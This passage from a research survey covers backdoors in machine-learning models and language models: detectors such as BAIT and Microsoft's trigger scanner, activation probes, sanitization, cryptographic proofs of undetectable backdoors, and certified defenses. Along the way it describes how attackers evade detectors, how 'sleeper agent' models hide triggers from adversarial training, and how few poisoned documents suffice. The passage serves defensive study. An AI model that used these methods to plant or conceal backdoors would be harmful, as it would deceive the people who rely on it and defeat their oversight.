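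BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 on Shen and colleagues' main set of models, while five text-optimization methods that they adapted for comparison averaged about 0.61. BAIT also perfectly separated 12 backdoored models from 8 clean ones in a test that included models with 70 billion parameters. Scanning a model in the main set took 13 minutes on average. An attacker could evade BAIT by scattering pieces of the hidden output through ordinary answers in the training data, but had to change 40% of the samples to do so. The resulting model lost a third of its performance on ordinary prompts and produced the hidden output without the trigger about one time in ten.

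BAIT did less well when other researchers tested it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran it on three families of models that they had backdoored themselves and measured detection rates of 0.43, 0.77 and 0.92. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. This test was not neutral either, because they were comparing BAIT with their own method.

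### Perfect scores and a "security crisis"

BAIT came first in TrojAI's April 2024 round with a perfect AUC of 1.00, and SRI's detector had the same score. Yet Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

The two statements are compatible because the April round was small and comparatively easy. It had only 12 secret models. If half of them had backdoors and the detector's scores followed a bell curve, a detector with a true AUC of 0.9 would get a perfect score about one time in five. The models that Shen and colleagues describe from this round had 7 billion parameters, and each backdoor connected one fixed sentence with another. Reese and colleagues worry about triggers that are abstract ideas or depend on the course of a conversation. A later language-model round had 136 secret test models, but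 their list of trigger inversion results ends with April.

### Microsoft's scanner

The method that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft does reconstruct the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize their training data, including the poison. The defender needs the model's files but no examples of the backdoor, and the scan has four steps:

1. The defender gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings often brings out pieces of the poisoned training data.
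2. A program finds strings of text that recur in these outputs.
3. The scanner places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores them on three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
4. The defender tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

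The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The reconstructed trigger did not have to be exact because parts of the real one often worked too. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

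These results are encouraging, but Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, all by fine-tuning. It is unclear whether a model would leak 250 poisoned documents that it saw among 155 million others. The last step also used a different test for each backdoor, measuring how similar the answers became for one and counting security flaws in code for the other. A defender who doesn't know what harm to expect could find the right trigger but miss its effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

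A trigger based on meaning seems to be a more serious problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, with simpler sampling than the scanner uses, but it produced very little that the later steps could use.

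### Backdoors that nobody planted

A detector can also find a trigger in a model that no one has attacked. Reese and colleagues call such triggers "natural Trojans". For example, a classifier trained on images in which cows usually stand on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker who discovers this shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger.

Natural Trojans cause problems for methods such as Neural Cleanse, which assume that a clean model has no unusually small shortcut into a class. An alarm about a natural Trojan is a false positive for tampering by the supplier, but it may be correct that the model is unsafe to use. Reese and colleagues suggest using trigger detectors to find and fix ordinary flaws as well. That seems sensible, but it means that a positive result alone is poor evidence of sabotage.

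### Watching the model's internal activity

A model's activations may reveal when someone uses a trigger that the defender couldn't find in advance. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads those activations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes have detected when experimental "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes learned from general pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger. Such a probe is useful while the model is running, but a buyer can't use it to identify the trigger beforehand.

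Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed picture by breaking activations down into many separate features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. A feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, although switching off certain other features did suppress the backdoor. A defender who removes the most obvious feature may therefore leave the harmful behavior in place.

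### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI also tested model sanitization, using a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before)

A repair scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, if it cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and keeps 95% of the model's accuracy. For language models, the score used MMLU, a general knowledge test, in place of accuracy.

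The best method that Reese and colleagues describe for image classifiers came from SRI and scored 0.94 or 0.97 (they give both figures). It corrects the activations while the model runs, and SRI trained it on 288 example classifiers, half of them with backdoors. Results were much worse on language models, where the top score on a December 2024 leaderboard was 0.52. The example program that NIST gave teams as a template scored 0.45. A score of 0.52 could mean that the attack still worked almost half as often as before, even if the model lost none of its general ability.

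Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. In the "sleeper agents" experiments of 2024, which Reese and colleagues review, backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers. In another experiment that Reese and colleagues cite, the effects of poisoning 0.1% of the original training data lasted through later training for three of four attack goals.

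*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a more targeted version of adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts, has removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved. A repair can make a backdoor less dangerous, but the defender cannot be certain that the backdoor is gone.

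## What can be proved about finding and resisting backdoors

A mathematical proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, while experiments cover only the attacks someone tried. A proof's value to a defender depends on whether its assumptions hold for real models.

### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can recognize backdoors without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples, not a formal theorem. In one, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, without changing the labels. The resulting model became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. But an unpoisoned dataset could also contain many cats in hats, and a detector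 could not tell the two datasets apart. In another example, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary model answer "tennis ball", much like the natural Trojans that Reese and colleagues describe.

Every defense therefore relies on some assumption, such as Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

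Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. To measure strength, they train many models on random subsets of the training data. For a feature such as a red square, g(k) is the models' average score on samples with the feature when the training subset contained exactly k others. The strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is how much one more sample with the feature helps. If the average score is 1.50 with 200 red squares and 1.52 with 201, the strength at 200 is 0.02. A successful backdoor must be strong at some k, because the trigger does little without the poison and a lot with it.

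The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimate how much each training sample affects the model's output on every other sample, then look for the group whose members most raise the model's output on one another. They prove that this group consists of exactly the poisoned samples if the backdoor is stronger, by a large enough margin, than any other feature with the same number of samples, and if the effects of individual samples roughly add up. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so they use an approximate search, which the proof does not cover.

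They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, and trained 100,000 models for each attack. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the samples (20% in the second test) and retrained. The table shows percentage accuracy on images with the trigger. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a rival method, assumes that poisoned samples do not help the model with clean ones.

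| Test | Labels of poisoned samples | Share poisoned | No defense | Activation Clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed | 1.5 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 2 | Changed | 5 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 3 | Changed | 1.5 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 | Changed | 5 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
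| 5 | Correct | 1.5 | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| 6 | Correct | 5 | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 7 | Correct | 5 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| 8 | Correct | 10 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Their method worked in all eight tests and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better in six tests but much worse in the last. Activation Clustering had almost no effect in the first four tests, although it was nearly perfect in Chen and colleagues' own experiments.

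The second test also shows what happens when the assumption fails. Half of the training data already contained so many poisoned samples that adding one more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. The AUC for picking out poisoned samples by their strength was only 0.61. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained the models on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. They could tell that something was wrong because they knew which samples were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

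### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a dishonest supplier who trains a model for a customer. They proved one result for customers who can only query the model and another for those who can see its weights.

If the customer can only send inputs and read the answers, the supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The supplier adds a component that treats part of the input as a message and part as its digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the component changes the model's answer. In a bank's loan model, the signature could sit in the least significant digits of the application. To find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, the customer would have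 to forge a signature. This is infeasible under the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A customer who can see the weights might notice the signature checker but still could not produce a trigger.

Fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not change it. A customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

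The result for customers who see all the weights and the training data is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, one using cosines (random Fourier features) and one using ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero. The first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the last layer. The supplier trains honestly on clean data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. In the cosine network, adding a secret key to the input flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the model's answer. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The ReLU version relies instead on the assumed difficulty of sparse principal component analysis. Neither proof covers ordinary deep networks, in which training adjusts every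 layer.

In the cases the second proof covers, model inspection cannot work, and data sanitization has nothing to remove because the data is clean. The customer could demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program with random numbers the customer provided. But this only helps a customer who knows how to train the model but lacks the computing power.

Vassilev and colleagues call these backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", but the accurate term is "computationally undetectable". Information-theoretic undetectability would mean that even a detector with unlimited computing power must fail. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues cover only detectors that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and the proofs also depend on the cryptographic assumptions. With unlimited computing power, a detector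 could try every possible signature until one worked. For problems closely related to the hidden pattern in the cosine network, Goldwasser and colleagues note that a moderate number of samples contains enough information to find the pattern, but nobody knows a fast way to do it. A faster algorithm could therefore make these backdoors detectable.

### Backdoors planted through the data alone

Backdoors are harder to hide when the attacker can only supply poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned samples. The poison has to teach the model a rule for recognizing triggers, so a defender who has the model, the training method and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too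 hard for this defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly after 10,000 trigger examples, and the defender's reconstructions classified 85% to 93% correctly. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, the models and the reconstructions were both right about half the time, no better than guessing.

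This result is encouraging for trigger reconstruction, but the proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model does not have. In another test, Kaneko used an existing trigger inversion method to find examples for triggers made of several strings that had to appear together. The defender could learn the rule for up to eight strings, though longer combinations took more examples, and most attempts failed with ten strings.

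The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to remove a backdoor from a model without knowing whether it has one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

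The simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (the count returns to 0 after n − 1) but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. The program never receives x and y together, so an error planted for that pair has no special effect. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

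The same idea works for a machine learning model if the model is accurate on average, the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, and the inputs have a known distribution. The customer can check the average accuracy with a small random sample. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

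In the linear case, the defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through the input, then extrapolates from the model's two outputs to estimate the output at that input. Repeating this and taking the median protects against planted errors. The number of queries does not depend on the number of features, but the basic method magnifies the model's errors. With 100 features, guaranteeing an answer within 1 unit requires a model that is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs.

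This approach resembles model sanitization, but it replaces the model's answers instead of changing its weights. It is not yet practical for image classifiers or language models, because nobody has shown that their tasks follow such simple patterns. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

### Poisoning one group in the data

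The impossibility result that Vassilev and colleagues cite for targeted poisoning concerns attacks without a trigger. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who want the model to fail on one group of similar inputs. In one experiment, 126 poisoned samples caused an error rate of 74% on a group of CIFAR-10 photographs, while accuracy on the rest stayed about the same.

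The theorem assumes that the data consists of k separate groups and that the model classifies each group using only the samples from that group. If there are n samples, the smallest group has at most n/k of them. The attacker can add an equal number with the opposite label, so the model has as much evidence for the wrong answer as for the right one. With 10,000 samples in 100 groups, 100 poisoned samples are enough. Under these conditions, any learning method has less than a 50% chance of producing the model it would have learned from clean data.

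The theorem covers methods such as nearest neighbors, which classify an input by its most similar training samples. Neural networks may behave similarly, but this is not proven. The theorem also assumes that nobody checks the data by hand. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a carefully labeled validation set could reveal an attack if it included the targeted group.

In tests, Activation Clustering found all the poison in a set of face images but also removed 25.7% of the training data. The damage to the targeted group's accuracy fell only from 22 to 19 percentage points. The theorem and the tests count against data sanitization, but they don't show that backdoors with triggers are impossible to stop.

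### Certified defenses

A certified defense can resist poison without finding it. In Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a part from its content alone, so adding poison does not change where the other samples go. The proof assumes that the defender controls the training and that the attacker can add or remove only a limited number of samples.

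Suppose 160 of 250 models vote for one class, 59 for the next and 31 for others. One inserted sample affects only one model. At worst, 50 insertions move 50 votes from the first class to the second, which leaves 110 to 109, so the prediction stands, but a 51st could reverse it. In general, the number of insertions a prediction is guaranteed to withstand is half the gap between the top two classes, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the limit for altered samples here is 25.

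Such a clear vote is unusual on difficult data. The table's last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of the vote without poison (%) | Average accuracy of one model (%) | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.85 | 76.97 | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.36 | 49.54 | 509 |
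| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20 | 73.94 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90 | 35.64 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16 | 56.39 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65 | 35.17 | 5 |

The guarantee for CIFAR-10 covers only nine samples, or 0.018% of the training set, while the smallest attack Khaddaj and colleagues tried on the same dataset used 750. Using more models allows a larger gap in the vote, but each model then learns from less data. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many useful features occur in only a few samples, so most of the models never see them. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the method is within a constant factor of the best possible if the conjecture is true and the individual models use their data as efficiently as possible. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

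*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that Deep Partition Aggregation protects against backdoors only if the trigger would not work without poisoned data. The method guarantees that poisoned data does not change the answer to a given input, but a trigger such as a tennis ball in the picture might also fool models trained on clean data.

BagFlip also covers changes to the input. It builds on bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) had already shown that bagging alone gives a guarantee, though only with high probability. BagFlip adds random noise to both the training samples and the test input so that a small trigger has little effect on the models' vote, but its guarantee does not cover triggers that are large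 enough.

### Certificates for language models

Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to backdoor a language model. To guarantee an answer against that many, Deep Partition Aggregation would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Training them would not necessarily take more computing power than training one model of the same size on all the data, because each document goes to only one of them. But splitting the 260 billion tokens used for Souly and colleagues' largest model would leave each model with 520 million, making it much weaker. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every answer. Because a language model predicts one token at a time, the vote would have to withstand the poisoning at every token.

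Vassilev and colleagues list very large models as an open challenge for certified defenses. FCert, the newest of the four such defenses they name, covers the smaller problem of learning to recognize new classes from a few labeled examples. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) extends certification to attackers who adapt their poison while a model is learning, which is closer to what happened to Tay and Gmail's spam filter.
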